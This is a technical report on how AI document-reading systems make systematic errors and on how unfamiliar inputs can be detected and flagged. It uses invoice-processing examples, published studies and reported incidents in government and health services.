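The average size of an error is €10 in both cases, so the firm could not tell from that figure alone which problem it has. Over 100,000 invoices, the random errors typically add up to about €3,200, or 3 cents per invoice, while the systematic ones add up to €1 million. A small share of systematic errors can also outweigh many random ones. If 950 invoices have random errors and 50 from one supplier are all €10 too high, those 50 add €500 to the total, while the other 950 typically change it by €308.

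A case from the American government shows how large such errors can become. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used older OpenAI models to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that June that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, or more than $34 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to "Munch" Contracts Related to Veterans' Health* traced some wrong amounts to outdated versions of contracts and others to an irrelevant number on the page. It is unclear whether the contracts differed much from the models' training data, but random misreadings would not have produced the same value so many times. Lavingia acknowledged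 the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many such failures to shortcuts, decision rules that do well on ordinary test data but fail under different conditions. In the paper's simplest example, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

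A network could have passed the first test by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Test pictures with the same arrangement can't show which rule it uses. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help, because many accidental connections reflect how the world usually is. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a model can identify most photographs of cows from the grass.

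In a well-known medical example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

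A model trained to predict pneumonia from Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A separate model could tell which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. The hospital system alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia, since ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have it than every NIH patient gave an AUC of 0.861.

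The results within each hospital system suggest that the pneumonia model used this shortcut. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, which means that much of its high combined score came from telling the two apart. Zech and colleagues also trained models on groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of these two systems, and varied only how common pneumonia was in each half. When pneumonia was equally common in both halves, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the two training systems. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one half, the model did better on images from the training systems, but not on those from Indiana.

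The 0.815 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also could not rule out other differences between the hospitals. But the experiment with artificial groups is strong evidence for the shortcut, because the researchers created the difference themselves.

### Reliance on position

An invoice reader that takes the bottom number in the right-hand column as the total has learned a shortcut much like the one in the star and moon example. The shortcut works for the firm's forty existing suppliers, but the new supplier prints the amount due at the top right and ends the column with the pre-tax subtotal. For goods worth €1,000 with 21% tax, the reader returns €1,000 instead of €1,210, so the firm underpays every invoice from this supplier by the amount of the tax.

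Many document models receive each piece of text together with the coordinates of a box around it. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, include a test that moves or resizes these boxes at random and leaves the text and image unchanged. Each new box has to overlap the old one by at least 0.6, measured as follows:

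overlap = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

A box that moves sideways by a quarter of its width has an overlap of 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6, so these changes are small compared with a new template. When the researchers moved whole lines of text, the F1 scores of three models fell by these numbers of points:

| Model | Forms (FUNSD) | Receipts (CORD) |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv2 | 18.7 | 6.4 |
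| LayoutLMv3 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| ERNIE-Layout | 5.0 | 2.2 |

LayoutLMv3 lost only 0.5 points on a second set of receipts, SROIE, and 0.1 on a collection of questions about documents, which is scored differently. When the researchers also moved the matching parts of the image, the model's loss on forms doubled to 16.2 points, but its loss on SROIE stayed below half a point.

The difference probably arises because a model needs position to match answers to questions on a form, while the words on a receipt often show what each line is. The firm could therefore expect more trouble from densely packed forms than from simple receipts. The test measures how many errors small shifts cause, but does not show whether those errors all go in the same direction.

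Position can also mislead current general-purpose models. Peng and colleagues found cases where a model read the values in a table correctly but put them under the wrong headings. An arithmetic check may miss this error. If an invoice lists 12 units at €3 and the model returns 3 units at €12, the line still comes to €36. The payment is right, but the stock records are nine units short.

### Misread conventions

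A program can find the right characters and still misinterpret them. In Spain, "1.250 €" means one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. A program that treats the full stop as a decimal point returns €1.25, a thousand times too small. A program that ignores commas, because Americans use them to separate thousands, turns "12,50 €" into €1,250, a hundred times too large. Each mistake always shifts amounts written in the same format in the same direction.

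Dates are harder to check because many wrong dates look reasonable. A program that expects the month first can't misread 25/04, since there is no twenty-fifth month. It can misread only dates in the first twelve days of each month, except those like 03/03 that are the same either way, which makes 132 days, or about 36% of the year. Misread January dates all move later, so 02/01 becomes 1 February and the firm may pay late, while misread December dates all move earlier. Over a whole year these errors roughly balance, so they wouldn't show up in a yearly average.

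Choosing training examples that look like the new document doesn't solve the problem. SAIL, an earlier extraction method, gives a language model examples with similar text and layout to the page it has to read. Liu and colleagues show that these examples may follow different extraction rules from the new page, and that SAIL can miss available examples that follow the right one. Their own method uses a program for each group of documents. This works for variations already in the group, but documents from a supplier with a new convention can still fall outside every group.

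### New document types in old categories

Software that sorts documents usually has a fixed list of categories. If the list contains only invoices and credit notes, the software will put every document into one of the two. Suppose a supplier sends a monthly statement listing four invoices, totalling €6,000, that the firm has already paid. Like an invoice, a statement has a date, a list of amounts and a total. If the software treats it as an invoice, the firm may pay the €6,000 again, and the same error could happen every month.

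The VA tool made a similar error with a contract after returning "not found" for every field. It still classified the contract as cancellable, on the assumption that it covered administrative or support services. According to ProPublica, the contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had no information to support a decision either way, so the tool should have left the contract unclassified and passed it to a person.

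A fixed set of categories can also cause errors when the documents describe people. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* describes a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to scan résumés during a recruitment surge. Two sources told NBC News that the tool had grouped applicants without a law enforcement background with former officers, whose programme required only four weeks of online training. Many of these recruits went to field offices without proper training. NBC reported that the tool picked out people whose résumés contained the word "officer", such as compliance officers or applicants who wrote that they hoped to become immigration officers.

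### Invented text

A model that generates text can also produce words not on the page. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) calls this hallucination if the text is plausible but the image contradicts or doesn't support it. Adding a word that fits where the page has none is a hallucination, while reading a blurred "e" as "c" is an ordinary recognition error.

Researchers tested 17 freely available systems on 175 pages from an archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The pages were black-and-white scans of microfilm, many of them badly degraded. Where the researchers could give their own instructions, they told the models not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable text as illegible. In one region of a page with no recoverable text, most of the models they compared still wrote plausible words. Different models wrote different words, which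 suggests that the words came from patterns in the models' training data instead of the image.

Models sometimes invented text even where the page was clear. They added names to lists of people and replaced the names of people and countries with others. In an archive that investigators use to identify victims, such an error could place someone at an event they had nothing to do with. The equivalent error on an invoice would be replacing a company's name with a similar, better-known one.

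These errors have little effect on the usual score, which is the share of characters someone would have to change to correct the text. The best model by this measure, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning on, had a median error of 1.7% per page, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional OCR system. Its mean error was 11.2%, slightly worse than that system's 10.2%, because it failed badly on a few pages. Gardella and colleagues describe the kinds of invention but do not count how often each occurs, so a firm can't use their work to estimate a rate.

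*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why models invent text when part of a page is unreadable. Training data seldom includes damaged documents labelled to show which characters are unreadable. Developers also tend to assume clean pages when they train models to follow instructions. A model therefore gets many examples of filling in an answer and few of leaving a gap.

He and colleagues built a test with 400 examples from identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents, and covered or blurred parts of the answers. A correct response includes the characters that a person can still make out and leaves spaces for the rest. GPT-4o scored 30 out of 100 for similarity to the correct response, and a much smaller model that they had trained for this task scored 58. The smaller model did about as well on ordinary documents as it had before the training, so training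 can reduce the problem without much loss elsewhere. The low scores don't reflect only invented text, because GPT-4o scored even lower on the clear characters. Newer models may do better.

Models may be especially prone to misreading text without an obvious meaning. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), which looks at text in photographs of everyday scenes, reports that models that read meaningful words accurately can fail when meaningless strings replace those words. Invoices contain many such strings, including part numbers and bank account numbers, and a single wrong character in one of them can matter more than a misspelled sentence.

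More recent models still have this problem. In 2026 tests by Peng and colleagues, models often wrote plausible but wrong text when seals were unclear. Some also produced unrelated English when reading less common scripts. The invented text tends to resemble what was common in the training data, so the same kind of error can recur even when the exact words differ.

### Omitted rows and pages

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong values because the output may contain no sign that anything is missing. Suppose the first page of a two-page invoice ends with "carried forward: €4,200" and the second page gives a total of €6,900. A system that processes only the first page may return €4,200 as the total. Such errors will nearly always understate the totals of long invoices, except where the later lines are discounts or credits.

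Gardella and colleagues found that models skipped text at the beginning, middle or end of a page. Sometimes a model began correctly and then kept repeating the same fragment, often when it reached a long row of dots. Price lists and tables of contents commonly use such rows to connect an item with a number, so models could fail repeatedly on the same kind of page.

The surrounding software can also cause omissions. The VA tool gave its model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model the department already had under contract. The tool therefore missed anything later in a long contract. Its instructions included cancelling contracts related to diversity programmes, but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such details were very unlikely to appear in the first few pages.

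Speech systems make similar mistakes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports on errors collected by Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. One consultation summary left out the consultant's instruction to the patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication, an omission that readers could not have detected from the summary alone.

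### Errors concentrated on one group

A systematic error may affect only the people or companies whose documents share a feature. Suppose a lender uses software to read payslips, and one large employer prints net pay where most employers print gross pay. An employee who earns €3,000 before deductions and €2,300 after will appear to earn 23% less than they do. The lender might then refuse loans to many of that employer's staff, even though the software's overall error rate is low.

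Language can also cause systematic errors. Peng and colleagues tested text recognition in 32 languages. Performance declined most consistently across model families on Arabic. Models did not always score similarly on languages that share an alphabet, so a good result in Spanish gives only limited assurance about performance in Luxembourgish.

The test has 640 samples, an average of only 20 per language, so a few difficult pages can strongly affect one language's score. Claude Opus 4.8 did well in many European languages, but its scores dropped severely on the Chinese and English samples. A lack of training text is unlikely to explain these drops, but the particular pages or their format might. A firm that finds a low score for one language would need to look at individual errors before blaming the language itself.

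### How an error spreads

Most systems that use a document reader's output have no access to the original page, so mistakes like the subtotal error can be harder to correct. Suppose the new supplier sends 60 invoices in a year, each for €1,000 plus €210 tax, and the reader returns €1,000 every time. If clerks correct 20 of them, the firm underpays the other 40 by €8,400 in total, and the supplier may send reminders or charge late fees.

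The error then enters the accounts. If the accounting software assumes that the €1,000 includes tax, it records a cost of €826 and tax of €174 instead of €1,000 and €210, so the firm reclaims too little tax. A manager who compares suppliers sees prices 17% too low for this supplier and may order more from it. A check against past invoices might flag €1,210, the correct amount, as unusually high.

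The firm may later use its records to retrain the reader. For this supplier, 40 of the 60 training examples now give the subtotal as the correct answer. If the firm tests the new model on records with the same mix, a model that always returns the subtotal scores 67% and one that always returns the correct total scores 33%, so the firm would choose the wrong model. The mislabelled pages that Larson and Leach found in RVL-CDIP had a comparable effect, since models trained on them did worse on new documents. To avoid this, the firm can record which values a person has checked against the page and use only those for training and testing.

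A British health record shows part of this chain. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had recently been to hospital with tonsillitis. Around that time, Annie, an AI tool that suggests summaries of incoming medical documents, generated an entry in his record containing chest pain, probable heart disease, type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses, none of which was correct. The entry also gave the sender as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

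According to the National Health Service (NHS), a staff member noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The false diagnosis of diabetes then presumably led to the screening invitation. A nurse questioned it at a routine blood test the next day, and the nurse and the patient found the entry together. The NHS representative called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes were fairly inevitable if an AI system produced completely inaccurate summaries.

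Both explanations can be true, since the wrong entry required both a bad summary and a failed correction. The company behind the tool did not answer Nolan's questions, so it is unknown whether the original letter was unusual. The address looks like placeholder text, which would fit a tool that invented a sample letter instead of misreading a real one.

### Which errors an organisation could list in advance

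Engineers often list the ways each part of a machine can fail and estimate how often each failure will occur. Khlaaf warns against simply transferring these methods to AI. Hardware fails at random, for example from radiation damage, at a rate engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, because the same cause produces the same failure until somebody changes the design. Such a list would therefore reveal little about an AI reader that always confuses the subtotal with the total.

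A list can still be useful if it starts from the documents and the task. An experienced accounts clerk could probably have named most of the kinds of error above before the firm bought any software. Naming the exact conditions that trigger them is harder:

| Kind of error | What a firm can list and test before use | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on position | Totals, dates and invoice numbers in different places | Other cues the model uses, such as a typeface or logo |
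| Misread conventions | Date and number formats by country | A supplier that departs from the usual format |
| New type in an old category | Statements, reminders and customs forms, with an "other" category | Types of document nobody has thought of |
| Invented text | Blurred, stamped or covered fields | Substitutions in clearly printed text |
| Omission | Long invoices, with checks on page counts and sums | Missing text that no count or sum depends on |
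| Concentration on one group | Known languages, suppliers and employers | Groups that the firm does not record |

Misread conventions are the easiest errors to list, because there are only a few common ways to write dates and amounts. Other shortcuts are much harder to list. Geirhos and colleagues describe image models that use patterns almost invisible to people, and report that the pneumonia model could recognise a hospital from a metal token on the X-ray. A doctor listing possible causes of error might have included differences between patients or scanners, but would have been less likely to think of the token.

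Specialists can also be wrong about which data contains shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset because its images all came from one region. But models trained on it also did well on new images from the same source and poorly on images from elsewhere.

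## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score how unfamiliar an input is, tend to catch inputs that differ plainly from the training data and miss those that differ subtly. When most inputs are familiar, even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### How detectors score an input

Many detectors use numbers that a classifier calculates anyway. Suppose software sorts incoming post into invoices, credit notes and reminders. For each page it calculates three raw scores, called logits, which we can write as f₁, f₂ and f₃. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

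pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) ÷ (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + exp(f₃))

The simplest detector flags a page if the highest of these probabilities is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this method as a baseline for later research. They warned that the probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. When their classifier for handwritten digits was given pictures of random noise, its highest probability averaged 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so the score still separated most of them from the noise.

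Softmax discards some useful information because it depends only on the differences between logits. If one page has logits of 10, 2 and 1 and another has 5, −3 and −4, the highest probability is 99.95% for both. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

energy = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + exp(f₃))

The energy is about −10 for the first page and −5 for the second. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so a threshold of −7 would flag only the second page.

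Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training examples, using the classifier's features, or internal values. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

distance = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z stands for the new input's features, scaled to length 1, and z₍ₖ₎ for those of the k-th nearest training example. With k = 50, a page counts as familiar only if at least 50 training pages have similar features. An older method, the Mahalanobis distance, compares the page with the average features μ of the nearest category:

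distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ describes how much each feature usually varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, a difference of 4 adds 16 to the squared distance for a feature that typically varies by 1, but only 1 for a feature that typically varies by 4.

A developer can also train several models from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. This calculation uses entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain and 1 bit when it gives two options equal probability:

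disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If one model gives a 100% probability that a page is an invoice and another gives a 100% probability that it is a credit note, the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both models give each option 50%, the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because their predictions are identical, even though both are uncertain.

For a language model that writes out the fields, a firm can measure confidence using the probabilities of the tokens (pieces of text) the model generated. It can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. All three scores can be high when the answer is wrong. *VERDICT* (2026), a paper on document extraction, notes that a model that processes images can give a fluent, confident answer from language patterns alone.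 It cites a test that blanks out the image and penalises any remaining confidence.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Developers usually set a detector's threshold using familiar data, because they seldom have a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, which the pneumonia example called AUC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

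Another measure, the false alarm rate at 95% detection, is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs. It is easy to confuse with FPR95, which many papers report. Liu, Sun and their colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of *familiar* inputs pass, and their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. An FPR95 of 30% therefore means that the detector misses 30% of unfamiliar inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones.

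Suppose a large company receives 10,000 documents a day, of which 200 are unfamiliar. Its detector flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the other 9,800. That makes 190 correct alerts and 1,960 false ones, or 2,150 in total. Under 9% of the alerts are correct, and the detector misses ten unfamiliar documents. If each alert takes a clerk one minute to check, the company needs about 36 hours of clerical work a day.

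The company could make the detector less sensitive to save time. The table assumes that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar documents follow bell curves of equal width, with the distance between them set to match the figures above:

| Unfamiliar documents found | Missed | False alarms | All alerts | Share correct | Clerks' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 2 | 4,277 | 4,475 | 4% | 75 hours |
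| 190 | 10 | 1,960 | 2,150 | 9% | 36 hours |
| 180 | 20 | 1,118 | 1,298 | 14% | 22 hours |
| 160 | 40 | 490 | 650 | 25% | 11 hours |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 163 | 61% | 3 hours |

Each further document takes longer to find. Finding 180 documents instead of 160 takes 32 minutes of clerks' time per extra document, while finding 198 instead of 190 takes almost five hours for each. That may be worthwhile if a missed document could lead to a million-euro overpayment, but not if the typical mistake costs €10.

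The detector in this example has a high AUROC, 96%. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of alerts that are correct does. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a real example from a classifier of news stories. Stories on unfamiliar subjects made up only 4.5% of the test stories. The AUROC for detecting them was 92%, but the share of alerts that were correct, averaged over different detection rates, was 56%.

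### Results on different kinds of unfamiliar input

The same detector can do well on one kind of unfamiliar input and badly on another. Sun and colleagues trained a network on small photographs in ten categories and tested detectors on images from five other collections. With the threshold set to let 95% of familiar images through, the detectors missed these percentages of unfamiliar images:

| Score | Average | Best collection | Worst collection |
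|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 58 | 45 | 66 |
| Energy | 38 | 10 | 55 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38 | 6 | 84 |
| Nearest neighbours | 29 | 19 | 48 |
| Nearest neighbours, different training | 11 | 2 | 23 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the network to give images of the same category similar features. This improved detection more than switching from energy to nearest neighbours did, so a firm may gain little from adding a detector to a model whose features are poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

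Text detectors vary just as much. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that uses information about each token instead of a simple average over the text. The method reduced FPR95 from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation task, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on English to French translation.

Similarity to the training data explains part of this variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper text. The probability the model gave its most likely label separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but from words in blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers, with an AUROC of only 61%. A detector trained on invoices could have the same difficulty with an invoice in a new layout. Even new document types can be hard to detect, as in the RVL-CDIP tests described earlier.

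### Confidence under distribution shift

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and adds up the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Because the ECE is an average, it can hide a serious problem. The earlier invoice reader gets 98% of familiar documents and 60% of unfamiliar ones right. Suppose it gives 96% confidence to every document. If 5% of documents are unfamiliar, it is right 96.1% of the time and the ECE is only 0.001, although its confidence on unfamiliar documents is 36 points too high. If 25% are unfamiliar, the ECE rises to 0.075. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore recommends measuring calibration separately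 for each category of document. It also recommends measuring calibration for the unit the firm acts on, such as a field or a whole document. A model can be confident about every digit of an amount and still record a debit as a credit.

In the best-known test of calibration under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran image classifiers on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the logits by one number chosen to match confidence to accuracy on familiar data. It worked on familiar images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. For classifiers that sorted photographs into ten categories, the expected calibration error on the worst quarter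 of the distorted test sets was at least 0.29 without any correction, 0.18 with temperature scaling and 0.11 when the predictions of ten models were averaged.

Averaging the predictions of several models worked best in most of their tests, and five models gave most of the benefit. But in a test on bacterial DNA from both familiar and unfamiliar species, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

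Newer language models can also be poorly calibrated on documents. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) examined 267 fields that GPT-4o extracted from real invoices, of which about 73% were correct. The expected calibration error was 0.245 for token probabilities, 0.163 for the model's stated confidence and 0.075 for agreement among five answers. Kumar didn't choose the invoices for being unfamiliar, so these figures describe ordinary use.

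Kumar then trained a separate model on invoices to predict which fields were wrong, and applied it to receipts without retraining. Its ECE rose from 0.199 to 0.237. Adjusting its scores with verified answers from receipts lowered the ECE to 0.025. A firm can therefore restore calibration for a new type of document once it has enough checked examples, but it won't have them when the first documents arrive.

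### Unfamiliar documents and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss most errors in the 10,000-document example. If the reader gets 98% of the 9,800 familiar documents and 60% of the 200 unfamiliar ones right, it misreads 196 familiar documents and 80 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would send all 200 unfamiliar documents to clerks, including the 120 read correctly, but would not flag any of the 196 misread familiar documents.

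Real detectors also miss some unfamiliar inputs. To support their objection to common detectors, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The classifier was 95% accurate on the familiar categories, but the Mahalanobis distance barely separated dogs from familiar images (an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance), because the features that distinguish cats from trucks do little to distinguish cats from dogs.

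Detectors can also flag familiar inputs. Photographs that contain several objects make a classifier unsure which label to choose, even when it was trained on many of them. Detectors that use this uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Similarly, a detector might flag a faint invoice from a long-standing supplier but accept a clearly printed statement as an invoice.

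To find out how much better a detector could be, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real detector wouldn't have. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95% on a difficult set of images. Performance improved only slowly as models got larger. Using disagreement between several models isn't a complete solution either. As the amount of familiar training data grows, models agree more closely, including on unfamiliar inputs, so their disagreement becomes less useful for detection.

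Developers can instead train a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues did this with a large collection of unlabelled images and reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that the model missed from 33% to 3%. If no such examples are available, a language model can write them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar text collections. The generated examples greatly reduced false positives, in some cases to zero.

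This approach depends on the examples resembling what arrives later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly treated bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another of their tests, training on unfamiliar examples lowered accuracy on distorted images by more than 10%, because the model had learned to give low confidence to anything unusual. For an invoice reader, this could mean more alerts about new layouts and more errors in reading them. Li and colleagues suggest that when the right answers stay the same, as with most new layouts, developers may do better to improve the model's accuracy on unusual inputs than to flag them.

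One might also train a model to estimate how common each input is in the training data, p(x), and flag rare ones. Li and colleagues object that a detector should compare how likely the input is under other distributions with how likely it is under the training distribution:

p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x)

An input can be rare among familiar documents and even rarer elsewhere, so a low probability alone doesn't show that it is unfamiliar. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a method for language models that uses the ratio between a text's probability under a general model and its probability under the same model after further training on familiar text. If training on invoices hardly raises a document's probability, the document is probably not much like them.

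### Why no detector works for every shift

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can succeed against every possible kind of unfamiliar input. They call detection learnable if a method's error approaches the lowest possible level as the number of familiar training examples grows, whatever unfamiliar inputs arrive. This requires the following condition to hold for every weight α from 0 up to 1:

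lowest combined error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

The condition fails if the same page could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a supplier's statement looks exactly like an invoice once the scanner has cut off the heading. A detector that accepts all such pages makes no errors on invoices, and one that rejects them all makes no errors on statements, so the right-hand side is zero. No single detector can do both, so the left-hand side is above zero. More invoices wouldn't help, because they don't show how often statements will arrive.

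Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible even without such overlap, if the range of possible unfamiliar inputs is wide enough. But they found narrower conditions in which it is possible, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers need different methods for different situations.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker definition of learnability, which roughly lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case, with no single limit. Several of the negative results then become positive. The theory therefore rules out a vendor's promise to detect anything unfamiliar, but a firm still has to test how well a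 particular detector works on its own post.

### Predicting errors directly

A firm mainly wants to know which extracted fields are wrong, and it can train a second model to predict this. The firm records signals about each field extracted from past documents with verified answers, then trains the model to use those signals to tell right values from wrong ones.

Kumar's version has GPT-4o read each invoice twice. One prompt asks for each field by name, and GPT-4o tends to invent values when a field is missing. The other asks for whatever the document contains, and GPT-4o tends to miss less prominent fields. Since the two prompts cause different errors, a disagreement between their results is a useful warning of a mistake. The error predictor combines this with other signals, such as the OCR software's confidence and the sharpness of the image around the value.

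*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from the Singapore bank OCBC. It checks whether the text is legible, whether a field's value is where that field usually appears on similar pages, and whether a second AI model returns the same value. To find similar pages, the system divides each page into a 32 × 32 grid, marks the squares that contain text and retrieves the 50 past pages with the most similar pattern.

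These are the AUROCs for separating right values from wrong ones. Kumar tested GPT-4o, and Jin and colleagues tested the other two models:

| Documents | Model | Stated confidence | Agreement among five answers | Trained error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | GPT-4o | 0.692 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Real invoices | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.911 |
| Real invoices | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.702 | 0.660 | 0.908 |
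| Synthetic invoices | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.614 | 0.605 | 0.990 |
| Synthetic invoices | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.597 | 0.544 | 0.996 |
| Advertising forms | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.597 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Advertising forms | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.550 | 0.560 | 0.934 |

Asking the same model five times helps little because many of its errors are systematic. If it mistakes the subtotal for the total, it may return the subtotal all five times. A second model is more likely to make a different error, though two models with similar training could make the same one. Kumar also found that OCR signals alone (0.896) did slightly better than GPT-4o's token probabilities and their spread (0.880), which suggests that many errors come from pages that are hard to read.

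Familiarity is still useful as one signal among many. The strongest signal in the OCBC system was the number of similar past pages that supported a value's position. For a truly new template, the system has no similar pages, so it falls back on where the field appears across all documents, which adds little. Jin and colleagues expect that the system will send such documents to clerks and that new templates will become familiar after a few occurrences. But their main results don't separate new templates from old ones, so they don't show how well this works for a new supplier.

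Kumar's test on receipts gives some evidence about new kinds of document. The error predictor's AUROC fell from 0.928 on invoices to 0.858 on receipts, but was still better than any of the language models' own scores in the table. The invoice test included only about 70 wrong fields, so small differences between methods on invoices could be due to chance.

Combining signals has helped in other systems with several components. *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested systems for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue on artificially corrupted data. Some components reacted strongly to unfamiliar inputs and others hardly at all, and not every component's score was closely related to errors in the final output. Rejecting inputs based on unfamiliarity and uncertainty improved performance by up to 38%. The developer of an invoice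 reader would also need to test which of the OCR, layout and field assignment scores best predict a wrong field.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, if one assumption holds. Suppose the firm has 99 documents whose types a clerk has verified. For each one, it calculates a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct type. It uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold. For a new document, the software lists every type whose surprise score is no higher than the threshold. The firm can automate documents with exactly one listed type and send the others to clerks.

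The guarantee requires the new document to be exchangeable with the 99 others, which means that all orders of the 100 documents are equally likely. The new document's surprise score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the correct type.

This 90% is an average over all documents, so the list could still fail on unfamiliar ones. If 2% of documents are unfamiliar and the list is wrong for all of them, the average is still 90% as long as the list is right for 91.8% of the rest. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the documents the firm automates.

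Jin and colleagues use a related method that does limit the error rate among automated fields. Their system approves a field if its predicted probability of being right is at least λ. They use verified fields to choose λ so that, with high confidence, the error rate among approved fields stays below a set limit. A stricter limit requires more verified fields. For a single threshold chosen in advance, a firm would need to check 299 approved fields and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

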